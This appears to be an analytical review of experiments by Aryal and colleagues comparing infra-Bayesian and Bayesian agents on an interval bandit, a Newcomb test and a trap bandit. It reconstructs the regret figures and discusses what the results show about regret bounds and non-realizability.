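In the first experiment, nature picks new success probabilities for two arms in every round. The agent knows only that arm 1's probability lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2's between 0.4 and 0.8. Arm 2 has the higher minimum, so the infra-Bayesian agent always pulls it.

Aryal and colleagues compare the infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian agents that are certain of one corner of the allowed region. An agent that is certain the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4 always pulls arm 1. Its worst case is true probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8, where it loses 0.5 per round compared with the better arm. The infra-Bayesian agent's worst case is 0.7 and 0.4, where it loses 0.3 per round.

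The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage depends on that one prior. At the other three corners arm 2 is better, so Bayesian agents with those priors choose it too, as the infra-Bayesian agent does. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior over the region would also lead to arm 2, but they argue that a Bayesian has to choose some prior and the intervals do not determine which.

The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't minimize worst-case regret in this experiment either. An agent that pulled arm 1 at random in three eighths of the rounds would lose at most 0.1875 per round on average, because

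5/8 · 0.3 = 3/8 · 0.5 = 0.1875

The difference arises because the infra-Bayesian agent maximizes its guaranteed reward, while the experiment measures regret against the best arm for the true probabilities. The mixed strategy has lower worst-case regret but guarantees a reward of only about 0.36 per round, compared with 0.4 for always pulling arm 2.

The choice of benchmark also explains why Aryal and colleagues call their agent's regret linear. Regret measured against the better arm can grow by 0.3 every round. The √T bounds of Kosoy and of Appel and Kosoy apply to regret measured against the maximin value, which here is 0.4 per round. The agent has no regret by that standard, but it also has nothing to learn, so the experiment cannot show how fast such an agent learns.

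In a test on Newcomb's problem, the agent also had nothing to learn, since it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start. It correctly took one box when the accuracy was above 0.55 and both boxes when it was lower.

### The trap bandit

In the trap bandit, one arm succeeds with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to learn which is which. The world is either safe or risky. In a risky world, the better arm is also a trap that occasionally gives a reward of −1,000.

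All the agents start with even odds on which arm is better. The Bayesian agents also assign a prior probability to the world being risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent does not assign one. Some Bayesian agents choose greedily and others use posterior sampling. Regret is the expected shortfall from the best policy for the true world. That policy is to pull the better arm in a safe world and the worse arm in a risky one.

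| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior probability of risk | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | none | 4.5% | 9.6 | 125.8 |
| 99% | greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4.5% | 9.6 | 125.8 |
| 99% | greedy Bayesian | 1% | 64.5% | 624 | 960 |
| 99% | posterior sampling | 99% | 8% | 38.4 | 115.2 |
| 99% | posterior sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 580.8 | 950.4 |
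| 1% | infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 5.6 |
| 1% | posterior sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 7.6 |

The paper does not give the number of rounds or the probability of a catastrophe, but the results fit runs of 100 rounds and a probability of 1% per pull of the trap. A trap pull then earns 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 on average, which is 9.6 less than a pull of the other arm. A median regret of 9.6 means one trap pull, and a median of 624 means 65. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to the regret, so a regret of 39.6 means 99 such pulls.

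In both kinds of world, the infra-Bayesian agent works out which arm succeeds less often and stays with it, in case the other is a trap. In a typical run, it pulls the better arm once and the worse arm 99 times. This policy is nearly perfect in a risky world but nearly the worst possible in a safe one.

The greedy Bayesian agent with the 1% prior seems to keep pulling the trap until the first catastrophe, which proves that the world is risky. The chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 trap pulls is 63%, close to the observed rate of 64.5%. Posterior sampling does little better with this prior, because it plans for a safe world in nearly every round until a catastrophe occurs.

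A greedy Bayesian agent that knows which arm is better and gives risk a probability of α expects 0.7 − 10α from that arm and 0.3 from the other, so it prefers the better arm only if α is below 4%. A Bayesian agent that started with even odds on risk would therefore be cautious too. The experiment shows that a prior of 1% is disastrous when 99% of worlds are risky, but a prior much less accurate than 99% would have been good enough.

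When only 1% of worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution adds far more regret than it prevents. The median and 95th percentile leave out most of the Bayesian agent's losses in the rare risky worlds, where its expected loss is about 600. But these losses add only about 6 to its average regret, which stays well below the infra-Bayesian agent's 40 or so. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge this as a drawback of not assigning the risk a probability.

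A stronger competitor would be a Bayesian agent whose prior is chosen for the worst case. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) found that such priors lead to more robust policies than a uniform prior. Aryal and colleagues did not set out to test such an agent, but the greedy Bayesian agent with the 99% prior is close to one, since risky worlds are the worst case here. It has the same median regret and catastrophe rate as the infra-Bayesian agent, so in this problem a pessimistic prior gives the same protection as worst-case reasoning.

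### How far the tests bear on the theorems

In the trap bandit, the agent's regret of about 40 in a safe world disappears when regret is measured against the maximin value. Under a law that fixes which arm is better but leaves open whether that arm is a trap, the worse arm guarantees 0.3 per round and the better arm guarantees −9.3, so the maximin value is 0.3. The agent earns at least this much in a safe world.

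In a risky world the two standards agree, and the agent's regret comes from trap pulls made before it has identified the arms. Each observation favors the correct identification with probability about 0.7, so these mistakes soon become rare. A rough calculation gives about three trap pulls on average, or a regret of about 30, however long the run lasts. The agent therefore learns in the sense of the theorems, although the class contains only two laws.

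The experiment would be harder for the agent if the class also contained laws under which the better arm is never a trap. To have low regret in a safe world, the agent would then have to discover that it can use that arm. Suppose it tries the arm 500 times, stopping at the first catastrophe. Its chance of missing a trap is below 1%, and in a risky world these trials lower its total reward by about 950 on average. Over a million rounds, this is a loss of about 0.001 per round, compared with a gain of nearly 0.4 per round if the world is safe. Over 100 rounds, the agent cannot finish the trials. Regret bounds describe what happens as the number of rounds grows, and these runs are too short to show it.

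The trap bandit also doesn't test non-realizability, where the true world lies outside an agent's hypothesis class. In every run, each agent's class contains the true world, and even the badly wrong prior gives risky worlds a weight of 1%. Aryal and colleagues call this prior misspecified, but only its weights are wrong. The infra-Bayesian agent's belief is essentially a set of two priors over complete environments, one for safe worlds and one for risky worlds. This matches Pathak's proposal for credal sets, which does not address non-realizability.

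The interval bandit comes closer to that problem, because nature can change the probabilities by any rule, including one the agent can't represent. But the agent pulls arm 2 whatever it observes. None of the experiments makes an agent learn which law is true while nature freely chooses what the law leaves open. A simple experiment of this kind would give the agent several possible pairs of intervals and let nature vary the probabilities within the true pair.

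Aryal and colleagues list continuous states, large hypothesis classes and function approximation as open problems. They say some follow-up work is underway, and give priority to problems with several steps. No further experiments appear to be public as of early December 2026. The closest later work, by Kosoy and Pathak, is theoretical.
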